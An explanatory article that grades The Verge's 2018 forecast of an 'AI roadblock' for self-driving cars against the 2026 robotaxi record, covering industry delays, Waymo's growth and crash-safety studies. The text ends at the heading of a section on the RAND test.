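# The Verge's 2018 forecast of an AI roadblock for self-driving cars, graded against robotaxis in 2026

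## What did the article predict, and on what grounds?

The technology news site The Verge published Russell Brandom's article "Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock" on 3 July 2018, when several companies were promising driverless cars within a year or so. Brandom reported a worry among AI experts that such cars might take years or even decades longer. They blamed the limits of deep learning, the technique behind most of AI's recent progress, which copes badly with situations unlike its training examples. If the cars could not handle the many surprises on the road, an "AI winter" might follow, which is the field's name for a collapse of funding and interest after a period of hype.

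Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so there is a record to check the forecast against. But Brandom gave no dates or probabilities, and the grade depends a good deal on how one reads his terms.

### What the companies had promised

Expectations were still high at the end of 2017. Bellis (2019) recalled in *The hype cycle of autonomous vehicles* that Waymo (the self-driving company that grew out of Google), Uber and Tesla were all testing cars and preparing taxi services. Tesla was also taking advance orders for a "full self-driving" upgrade. By July 2018 the picture was more mixed. Waymo was testing its cars on public roads in Arizona. Tesla was selling Autopilot, which steers and brakes by itself but needs a driver ready to step in. Uber had paused its tests after one of its cars, with a safety driver at the wheel, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg,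 in Arizona in March.

Brandom opened with the industry's promises about self-driving cars. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had predicted in 2015 that a fully autonomous Tesla would arrive by 2018, and Google had named the same year. The parts supplier Delphi and Mobileye, an Israeli maker of vision systems for cars, planned a joint system for 2019. The start-up nuTonomy planned to deploy thousands of driverless taxis in Singapore that year, and General Motors planned a production car with no steering wheel.

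The first two dates are a little rough. Musk told Fortune (2015) that self-driving was "a much easier problem than people think it is" and gave Tesla about two years to reach complete autonomy, which points to the end of 2017. Google's project director, Chris Urmson, expected commercial use to begin between 2017 and 2020, according to the World Economic Forum's *The move to a driverless future* (2015). These small corrections matter less than Brandom's choice of the boldest forecasts. Established carmakers mostly pointed to 2025–2030, according to Leftlane News' *Musk*, a report on the same interview. A driverless car that arrived in 2024 would therefore be about seven years later than Musk predicted, but slightly earlier than most carmakers expected.

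The promises also involved different levels of automation, which the standards body SAE International defines on a scale from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car drives without a human driver, but only in a set area and under set conditions, such as one part of a city in fair weather. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere and at any time a person could. Delphi and Mobileye were building a Level 4 system, and a taxi fleet that stayed in Singapore would also have been Level 4. Musk wanted something much closer to Level 5. At the South by Southwest festival in 2018, in a clip that Retro Report later used, he promised self-driving for "essentially all modes of driving" by the end of 2019. Brandom called all of these "full autonomy".

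### From ocelots to car crashes

Brandom's main source was Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had founded an AI start-up that Uber bought. In *Deep Learning*, a critique released that January, Marcus (2018) had warned that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He described it as a statistical way of classifying patterns from sample data, using neural networks with many layers. A network takes in the pixels of a photograph, passes numbers through layers of connected units, and outputs a label. During training it receives a huge number of photographs with their correct labels, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the connections so that each photograph tends to produce the right label, without anyone writing down what an ocelot, for example, looks like.

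In Brandom's example, an image search that has processed thousands of ocelot pictures can tell whether a new picture shows an ocelot, which Marcus calls interpolation. The same system cannot recognize an ocelot from pictures of housecats and jaguars alone, even if it is told that ocelots fall somewhere in between. Brandom called the ability to do so "generalization", whereas Marcus's paper uses that word for both abilities and calls the harder one "extrapolation". Researchers still dispute where the line between interpolation and extrapolation falls, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) shows, but the rough distinction is clear enough to apply to driving, where some situations resemble the training data and others do not.

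Brandom then cited evidence that networks generalize even worse than researchers had assumed. He described a study in which a network labeled the same polar bear a baboon, a mongoose or a weasel from one video frame to the next, after only minor shifts in the background. He did not name the study, but it was probably *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018). If such small changes can alter the label, a network may fail even on images that look very similar to its training data.

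Marcus cited chatbots as a precedent. He told Brandom that companies had promised them in 2015, but they turned out to be no good because conversation takes more than collecting data. Firms lost faith and abandoned most of the projects. The warning was reasonable in 2018, but ChatGPT and its successors run on deep learning and vast amounts of data, so the analogy deserves little weight today.

Brandom therefore asked whether driving is a problem of interpolation or generalization. He conceded that it "may be too early to know", and Marcus agreed: "Driverless cars are like a scientific experiment where we don't know the answer." Marcus thought existing technology should manage driving to the extent that it means identifying familiar objects and following rules, but he worried about accident-prone situations, where surprising things happen.

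Brandom cited three crashes as evidence. In 2016 a Tesla Model S drove at full speed into a white tractor trailer, an error he attributed to the trailer's height off the ground and the bright sun reflecting off it. In the Uber crash of March 2018, the software classified Herzberg first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and changed its prediction of her path each time. In California a Tesla Model X steered toward a barrier and sped up just before impact, for reasons that were still unclear.

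He wrote that each of these looks like an edge case, a rare or odd situation that engineers did not plan for, but that nearly every car accident involves something unforeseen. A car that cannot generalize from past situations to new ones would keep having accidents.

That last step holds only if new kinds of unusual situations keep appearing on the road. If most of them recur, more driving will make them familiar and the accident rate will fall, which is what the industry was betting on. The three crashes don't show which is true, because they are too few to establish a rate or a trend. All three cars also had drivers. Two of the crashes involved Autopilot, and Uber's car had a safety driver.

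Companies were racing to collect more miles because they assumed the one with the most data would build the best system. At the end of the article, Marcus called big data a "crutch" and said there was "no proof that ever gets you to the level of precision" the cars would need. His claim that proof was missing was fair at the time, but it left open the possibility that the data would be enough.

### Pogo sticks and other objections

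The article's chief optimist was Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who had worked at the Chinese technology company Baidu and by then sat on the board of the self-driving start-up Drive.AI. Brandom asked him whether a modern system could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick if it had never encountered one. Ng thought many teams' cars could handle one at a crosswalk. He added that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be dangerous in any case, and that the industry should work with government "to ask people to be lawful and considerate" instead of building AI for the pogo-stick problem.

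Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, broadly agreed with the article's pessimism and was appalled by this passage. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, he pretended that a "Professor Confused" must have said it instead. He objected that self-driving cars had been promised to fit into existing streets and end traffic deaths, but now would do so only if every bystander changed their behavior. If governments could ask for that, Brooks wrote, they could start today by asking people not to drive drunk. He also predicted in passing that cities were more likely to confine self-driving cars to limited areas than to tolerate poor safety.

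Ng held to his position in August, telling the Los Angeles Times (2018) that people had learned not to stand in front of trains and to slow down around school buses, and would adapt again. Some history supports him. Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia, told the paper that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States largely because carmakers lobbied for it in the 1920s. Marcus replied that Ng was "just redefining the goal posts", and that if safety required keeping the cars apart from everybody else, the technology already existed in the form of trains. Uber and Waymo sided with the critics, at least publicly. Both said they meant to build cars for the world as it is, so it is reasonable to hold them to that harder standard.

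Two other people in the article complicate its thesis. One is Ann Miura-Ko, a venture capitalist on the board of the ride-hailing company Lyft. She said that expecting cars to go "from zero to level five" was a mismatch in expectations more than a failure of technology, and that the small improvements along the way were remarkable. She had a financial interest in the business, but her point holds regardless, because judging cars only against Level 5 means counting every lesser success as a failure.

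Mary Cummings, a professor at Duke University, drew a different lesson from the Uber crash, that perception and decision are linked. She said the software did nothing because it could not reliably identify what it was detecting, and the emergency braking was off because it had produced too many false alarms. Brandom cited her to argue that engineers cannot easily isolate deep learning's errors from the rest of the car. But her account also implies that somebody at Uber decided to switch the braking off, so the network's poor generalization was at most part of what went wrong.

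To get around the problem, Brandom wrote, many companies had shifted toward rule-based AI, in which engineers write specific behaviors into the system by hand. Axios' *A car that's better without a driver* (2018) reported similar experiments with hybrid systems that September. Brandom doubted that rules could contain the errors as long as perception depended on deep learning.

### Did the article quote Filip Piekniewski?

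The article neither quotes nor names Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher and blogger, though some accounts list him among the people Brandom quoted. The mistake is understandable, because he had written about two of the same themes. Brandom wrote that for "skeptics", whom he did not name, the disengagement reports showed progress "already reaching a plateau". In these reports, companies testing in California must record each time the software gives up control or the safety driver takes over. *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2018 update* (Piekniewski, 2018) had drawn the same conclusion from the same reports in February, while admitting that the trend was weak and rested on one or two data points. *AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018), published in May, five weeks before the article, forecast an AI winter outright, said the problems were most visible in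 self-driving cars, and praised Marcus for challenging the hype.

In *AI winter*, an October update, Piekniewski (2018) listed Bloomberg, Forbes, the BBC and VentureBeat among the outlets that had picked up that May post, and did not mention The Verge. One likely source of the mix-up is the Mind Matters blog post *Self-driving cars hit an unnoticed pothole*, which quotes Brandom at length and, a few paragraphs later, quotes Piekniewski from VentureBeat. Piekniewski may well have been one of the skeptics Brandom mentioned, but the wording does not establish it. The plateau reading should therefore be credited to Piekniewski, who wrote it earlier, and to Brandom, who put it in The Verge.

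### Four claims to grade

The article's claim about delay is that self-driving systems might need "years, if not decades" before they "reliably avoid accidents". Brandom attributed this to "growing concern among AI experts" and added that the delay could put full autonomy "out of reach for an entire generation". The lower end of the forecast is easy to satisfy, since a delay of two years past 2018 or 2019 would be enough. Nobody can test the upper end before the late 2030s. Brandom also never defined "reliably". He came closest when he cited an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. This suggests that human drivers are the benchmark.

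The plateau claim is riskier and therefore more interesting. Brandom wrote that if the cars could not generalize, they would keep having "fluke-y accidents" that would become neither rarer nor milder with time. The prediction is conditional, but it is measurable because it implies that accident rates and severity would stay flat as the cars gained experience.

Both predictions rest on a claim about the cause, that deep learning generalizes too poorly for self-driving. That claim could be wrong even if the cars came late, because money, regulation or ordinary engineering might explain the delay just as well. Brandom hedged here too, writing that improvement "may be harder than it looks".

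Brandom wrote that experts like Marcus were "bracing for a painful recalibration in expectations", a correction sometimes called "AI winter". That is milder than the usual meaning. The term dates from 1984, when AI researchers who had lived through the lean 1970s warned of a chain reaction: pessimism in the field, then in the press, then deep cuts in funding, then the end of serious research. In *AI winter addendum*, Piekniewski (2018) defined a winter in investors' terms, as what follows whenever returns fall short of the money invested, and he saw self-driving cars as the focus of that investment. A few bad years for car companies would be enough to fit Brandom's wording, while the older meaning requires a collapse across AI. The Verge also used the term to label the article, whose web address contains the words "ai winter", although the headline mentions only a roadblock. The address survives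 in a link from *Autonomous cars and robots beating clothes on rocks* (2018), a blog post published two days later.

"Full autonomy" also needs two grades, because it can mean Level 4 or Level 5. If it means Level 4 service, a robotaxi (a car that carries passengers for hire with nobody in the driver's seat) counts even if it never leaves one city. Most of the promises for 2019 were of this kind, and Brandom treated them as examples of what might not arrive. If it means Level 5, as Miura-Ko understood it and Musk's promises implied, a robotaxi in Phoenix is only a step toward full autonomy. Level 4 service exists in 2026 and Level 5 does not, so the verdict on the delay depends largely on which meaning the reader chooses.

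## How late did driverless cars come, and did an AI winter follow?

None of the promises Brandom listed came true on time. This only weakly supports his forecast, because he had picked some of the boldest dates in the industry. The length of the delays matters more, and several of the companies never delivered at all.

| Promise | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google: a fully autonomous car | 2018 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
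| Tesla: a fully autonomous car | 2018 | Public rides with no employee aboard began in Austin in January 2026; the software that Tesla sells to car owners still needs a driver's supervision |
| Delphi and Mobileye: a joint Level 4 system | 2019 | Never reached the market |
| nuTonomy: thousands of driverless taxis in Singapore | 2019 | Never appeared |
| General Motors: a production car with no steering wheel | 2019 | Never entered service; GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 |

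Google came closest. Waymo missed the date in Brandom's article by about two years but met Urmson's own window of 2017 to 2020 with less than three months left. Two of the failures belonged to one company, because Delphi bought nuTonomy in late 2017 and then renamed itself Aptiv. Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, carries passengers in a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, as General Motors had planned to do.

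### A first service, then a slump

Waymo opened its driverless service on 8 October 2020, letting ordinary customers ride with nobody in the driver's seat in an area of about 50 square miles in the Phoenix suburbs. Some accounts give an earlier date because the company launched a paid service, Waymo One, in December 2018, but those cars had safety drivers. In 2019 Waymo gave driverless rides only to a small group of customers who had agreed not to discuss them.

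That was 27 months after Brandom's article. If one small service counts as the arrival of driverless cars, the delay was short. But Waymo took over three more years to reach 50,000 paid rides a week, and much of the industry gave up in the meantime.

Drive.AI, a start-up with Andrew Ng on its board, closed in June 2019, and Apple hired many of its engineers. Uber handed its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Lyft sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million in April 2021. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, their joint venture, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off.

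In one tally from that month, 14 listed self-driving companies had lost an average of 81% of their value. Disappointment with the technology explains only part of this. Interest rates were rising and technology shares in general were falling, which hurts companies that expect to make losses for years. Several of the 14 had also gone public during the boom of 2020 and 2021, at prices that would have seemed far too high in most other years. But the 81% fall was far worse than the market's, and the closures had begun before rates rose.

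Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, looked for a while like an exception. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and in August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to run paid services there around the clock. On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

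Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV called the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety, saying that Cruise staff had not shown it the footage of the dragging. Cruise stopped running its driverless cars across the country, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the robotaxi business when it stopped funding it in December 2024. It cited the cost of expanding and growing competition, which by then came mostly from Waymo.

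### Half a million rides a week

Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 100,000 that August, 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. They grew tenfold in 22 months, doubling about every six and a half months. The company could grow slightly more slowly than that and still reach its target of one million a week by the end of 2026, which the Miami Herald reported in May.

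In November, Waymo still put its volume at more than half a million trips a week, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Companies tend to report round numbers, so the true figure is probably higher. In California, where the state publishes counts, Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard (2026) calculated in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that this was 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April.

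Waymo is very unlikely to meet its target. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg figures showing that Waymo had at least 3,800 cars in September, more than 2,100 of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If the cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, Waymo would give around 640,000 rides a week nationally. They are probably less busy, because Waymo opened in many of the other cities only this year. Herger guesses 4 million rides a month, which would put Waymo close to its target, but the guess assumes 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, nearly as many as the state counted in all of California. In an automated forecast, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, predicts that Waymo will report about 650,000 rides a week early next year and calls a million highly improbable.

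The service has spread to new cities faster than it has added riders. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that it reached 14 cities at the start of September, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. By the end of October it was in 15, though some outlets count 13 because they group cities into metropolitan areas. Waymo said in February that it would expand to more than 20 additional cities during 2026, so it is behind on that plan too.

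Mileage overstates this growth. Between July and September, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18% more than in the previous quarter, while the number of rides fell by 3%. The cars had no passengers for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been preparing for new territory, or that a pause in freeway service may have left them poorly distributed, but he notes that the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The first would be bad news for Waymo, while the effects of the other two should be temporary.

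### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese companies

Comparisons with Waymo's rivals can mislead, because some of the cars they call robotaxis have had an employee on board. When Tesla launched its service in Austin in June 2025, the driver's seat was empty, but a safety monitor in the passenger seat could stop the car. Public rides without a monitor started in January 2026. 刘 (2026) reported in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, for China's National Business Daily, that by June only about 20 cars were running without one, all in Austin. Tesla had meanwhile withdrawn 158 cars with safety staff from the Bay Area. Musk had planned to have 500 robotaxis by the end of 2025.

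Tesla's rollout sped up over the summer. In August its whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without safety monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September Tesla announced that its cars had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The same day, it began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater designed as a robotaxi.

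The total was close to 3.2 million kilometers (about two million miles) by the end of September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). Waymo drives that far in less than four days. The same report gives 1.74 million active subscriptions to the "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software that Tesla sells to car owners. Those owners must still watch the road, so their miles don't count toward Musk's promise.

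Zoox started offering driverless rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco two months later. The rides were free at first because a vehicle without a steering wheel needs a federal exemption before it can operate commercially. In May 2026, the Miami Herald described Zoox and Tesla as still trying to catch up.

Waymo's nearest rival in scale is Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu. It reached 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, about six months after Waymo reported the same number. Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis in November 2025, was charging for driverless rides in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and aimed to have more than 3,000 cars by the end of 2026. WeRide had driverless cars in Beijing and Guangzhou, and that month it started a commercial service in Abu Dhabi with no safety operators aboard. It began with safety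 operators in newer markets such as Riyadh, so only some of the cars in its total fleet were driverless.

Brandom's article was mostly about American companies, but the Chinese services matter for grading it. Several companies on two continents now run cars with nobody inside to take over, so Waymo's unusual patience and Alphabet's money can't alone explain the success of driverless cars.

### Where the cars still can't go

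All of these are Level 4 services, and they cover less ground than a list of cities suggests. In September, Waymo's service areas ranged from about 50 square miles in Houston, less than a tenth of the city, to 350 in Phoenix. By Herger's figures, they add up to roughly 1,600 square miles. Waymo added nearly 250 more in five places in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The new total is about 0.05% of US land area. That comparison is a little unfair because few people need a taxi in places like rural Nevada, but a Level 5 car would have to work there too.

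Bad weather also limits the service. In May 2026, Waymo paused its cars in Atlanta to improve how they detect flooded roads, and stopped service in Dallas and Houston before forecast storms, Quartz (2026) reported. Human taxi drivers also stay home in bad storms, but Waymo had to update its software before its Atlanta cars could return.

Freeways have been harder still. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. Before the pause, it offered freeway rides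 in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or 825 billion a quarter, so Waymo's share is about 0.006%, or one mile in every 16,500. Its cars carry no passengers for many of those miles.

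The business also loses a lot of money. Alphabet does not publish separate results for Waymo, but Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the division that includes it lost $2.05 billion between July and September on revenue of $372 million. A year earlier the loss was $1.43 billion. Some of that comes from Alphabet's other experimental businesses, and a company opening in a new city every few weeks can be expected to lose money. Even so, nobody has yet shown that robotaxis can pay for themselves at this scale.

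### How good was the forecast of delay?

If full autonomy means Level 4, Brandom's forecast of "years, if not decades" was right about years but wrong about decades. The public got its first driverless service about two years after the earliest dates in his article, though nothing resembling a normal taxi business existed in more than one or two American cities until 2024. The suggestion that full autonomy might be out of reach for a generation was also wrong, since many people who were adults in 2018 have now ridden in driverless taxis. If full autonomy means Level 5, the cars are already seven or eight years late, and the delay could still last decades.

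How much credit this deserves depends on which other predictions it is compared with. In 2018 it was easy to predict that Musk would miss a deadline, but harder to predict how late the industry would be, and Brandom's range was too wide to help with that.

Rodney Brooks was more daring and put a date on each of his technology predictions, which he had published that January and cited in his reply to The Verge. He expected a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited part of one major American city, no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, so on a plain reading he was eight years too pessimistic. He also expected driverless taxis in half of the country's 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028, and that prediction looks safe.

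Brooks has objected that cars are not really driverless if they rely on remote staff to help when they get stuck. By that definition, his 2032 date may still prove right. But passengers and regulators treat a car with nobody in it as driverless, and most of the promises Brandom was testing were for driverless cars in that sense. By that standard, Brooks's date was too late, which shows how easily even a well-informed skeptic could be too pessimistic. Brandom avoided the same mistake mainly by not giving a date.

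### The winter that came only for cars

Piekniewski had made the boldest prediction about an AI winter. In his May 2018 post he compared it to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come eventually but impossible to time. He thought the signs were already visible, because prominent researchers sounded less excited than before and deep learning seemed to be scaling badly. OpenAI had just estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, and Piekniewski saw no comparable improvement in results. He stood by the forecast in his October update.

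He was largely right about self-driving cars, his main example. For Ford, General Motors and the shareholders of those 14 companies, it was an AI winter by both his investors' definition and Brandom's milder one.

Private investment in AI as a whole did fall once, in 2022, when it dropped by about 27% to $92 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Technology shares were also falling at the time. ChatGPT came out that November, and the largest investment boom in the field's history followed. Piekniewski's argument about scaling held up especially poorly, because the companies that kept adding computing power built the new systems.

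Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI systems, had revenue of about $3.1 billion in the quarter when Brandom's article appeared. Xinhua (November 2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 37 times as much. Hong reported that Alphabet alone spent $51.4 billion on capital investment between July and September, more than double the amount a year earlier, and that most of it went to AI infrastructure.

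Investors have also returned to self-driving, or at least to Waymo, its leader. The company raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed $5 billion in October. But expectations have not fully recovered. In August 2018, a month after Brandom's article, Morgan Stanley analysts valued Waymo at $175 billion, when it had no commercial service.

The winter claim is therefore right if it means a few bad years for self-driving companies, but wrong in the usual sense of a collapse across AI. The usual sense should carry more weight because readers of a technology site in 2018 would have taken "AI winter" to mean trouble for AI as a whole. A collapse could still come, and it would be painful given the sums now at stake. But Brandom expected a winter because self-driving cars would disappoint people. The cars did disappoint people, and investors responded by putting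 their money into other kinds of AI.

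## Do driverless cars now reliably avoid accidents?

On city streets, Waymo's cars injure people far less often than human drivers do. They probably kill fewer people too, but they have not driven far enough to confirm this. The other companies have published too little data for anyone to judge them. Robotaxis still fail in strange ways, sometimes after a software update that was supposed to fix the problem.

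### One slow year

The plateau that Brandom's skeptics saw in 2018 lasted one year. Waymo's cars in California went from 0.20 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2016 to 0.18 in 2017, and Piekniewski wrote that progress "appears to be plateauing". He suspected that most of the remaining disengagements came from odd situations that require common sense, which better sensors could not supply. He was right to warn that the trend rested on one or two data points. In 2018 the rate halved to 0.09, or one disengagement every 11,017 miles, while Waymo more than tripled its driving in the state.

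In *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2019 update* (2019), Piekniewski conceded that the figures had improved "across the board", but still thought the cars were far too dangerous to deploy. He guessed that without the safety driver, a third of Waymo's disengagements would have ended in a crash, or one every 33,000 miles. His own family had driven about 60,000 miles since 2014 without causing a crash. His guess now looks much too high. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had a crash worth reporting to the police about once every 780,000 miles. Real improvement explains some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

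Disengagements are a poor measure because they only show that a driver took over, and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Companies also count them differently. Piekniewski believed that Waymo reported only takeovers that affected safety, while some rivals seemed to count even those made to steer around a stuck garbage truck. A company can improve its rate by sticking to easy roads, and one that moves to harder streets will look worse. Delphi reported no disengagements for 2018, but it had driven less than 300 miles.

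Piekniewski promised to "gladly acknowledge" that the cars were safer than people once disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over, fell well below the human crash rate. That test can't be used on robotaxis because they have no safety driver. But driverless cars have now covered enough miles for their crashes to be counted directly, which is a better test.

### Injuries on city streets

Waymo publishes a list of its crashes and its driverless mileage, which reached 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less frequent, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The counts include crashes in which somebody else hit the Waymo.

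The human rates come from police records for the same areas and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report. Its researchers published an earlier version of this analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025.

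The best outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, which is still awaiting peer review, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024 and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 159 of 736 crashes. Driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles, were involved in 64 of the 159.

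Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, though Waymo had driven very little there.

| Study | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers | Who did it |
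|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re insurance study | About 25 million | 92% fewer injury claims | Swiss Re, with Waymo |
| Waymo's 2025 journal paper | 56.7 million | 79% fewer injury crashes | Mostly Waymo staff |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes | IIHS, using Waymo's mileage |
| Waymo's current data | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes | Waymo |

The close agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because all four studies rely on Waymo's mileage and many of the miles overlap. The human benchmarks also differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and busy neighborhoods, which is reasonable and probably explains much of the difference. The comparison least favorable to Waymo would set its own broad count of injury crashes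 (0.67 per million miles) against the unadjusted human rate that IIHS found across all the cities (1.49), and Waymo's rate would still be 55% lower.

Piekniewski also objected to comparisons like these because test cars are new and well maintained, while the average American car is about 11 years old. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, compared Waymo with only cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and still found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims. Piekniewski also wanted to compare the cars with sober drivers, and estimated that leaving out drunk driving would at least halve the human death rate. Even if leaving it out also halved the human injury rate, Waymo's would still be 64% lower.

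A more serious problem is that many robotaxis are empty when they crash, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Jang (2026) estimated in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that this explains about 42% of the gap in severity between robotaxi crashes and human ones. It can't explain the whole reduction, though, because an airbag can go off in an empty car, and Waymo's rate of crashes in which any airbag deployed was also 82% lower.

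Waymo does best at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. It does worst in rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with 169, and in these the other driver usually runs into the robotaxi. Jang, who covered every company that files federal reports, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit.

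### What the critics say

Mary Cummings, whom Brandom quoted in 2018, has since advised the federal road safety agency and moved to George Mason University. She studied crashes in California from December 2021 to November 2023. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reported that she estimated Waymo's rate at about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles. The rate was nearly 1,400 for ride-hailing drivers and 224 for human drivers as a whole. Cruise had up to 3,000 crashes over the same distance, and Zoox up to 4,000.

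The comparison with human drivers is unfair to Waymo because companies then had to report almost any contact, including minor scrapes. Teoh and colleagues thought only 18% of Waymo's reported crashes might have warranted a police report. Applying that share to Cummings's figure gives about 180, slightly below her rate for human drivers. Cummings herself gave the rates little weight because the robotaxis had driven so few miles.

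Her main concern was "phantom braking", when a car brakes hard for something that isn't there. In nearly half of the crashes she studied, another vehicle hit the robotaxi from behind, about twice the share for human drivers. But Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended each other, although the confidence interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. Rear-end crashes make up a larger share of Waymo's total partly because its other crashes have fallen further. Some rear-end crashes may still be caused by bad braking, but a crash database is not well suited to identifying them.

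Cummings also described robotaxis that detected a car backing out of a driveway but neither slowed down nor honked, and others that hit the doors of parked cars as people opened them. Many human drivers would have anticipated the danger, so the criticism is fair even if the other driver was legally at fault.

Journalists have tried to determine fault by reading the crash reports. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* covered 45 crashes between February and August 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The Waymo was not moving in 24 of them, and another vehicle rear-ended it in seven more. However, Waymo writes the descriptions in its reports. Jang had a language model classify companies' crash reports from the text alone, and it recognized only seven of 26 crashes in which the recorded damage showed that the driverless car had hit the other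 vehicle. This gives some reason to doubt finer judgments about blame, although the count of stationary cars is hard to dispute.

A July 2026 report by the group Impact NYC said that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall than New York's for-hire cars, but a much higher rate of serious ones. Miller (2026), who writes a newsletter on transport, called this conclusion wrong. Waymo has no commercial service in New York, so the report had to compare that city's drivers with robotaxis in other cities. Crash rates vary so much between cities that this comparison is weak evidence.

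### Tesla and the Chinese fleets

Nobody can do a similar calculation for most of Waymo's rivals. Since 2021, American companies have had to report crashes, but not miles driven, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

Some observers have estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about three times as often as human drivers while they still had safety monitors, but the estimate is uncertain. At the human rate in the IIHS study, Tesla's roughly two million miles without monitors would include only about eight crashes, so a few more or fewer would substantially change the comparison with human drivers. Tesla may be as safe as Waymo or much less safe, and Waymo's record doesn't show which.

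The Chinese fleets are bigger, but even less is known about them. The companies that run them announce rides and mileage, and the American crash database does not cover their cars. Apollo Go's ride counts show that Baidu can run a large service, but they don't measure how often its cars hurt people.

### Has Waymo passed the RAND test?

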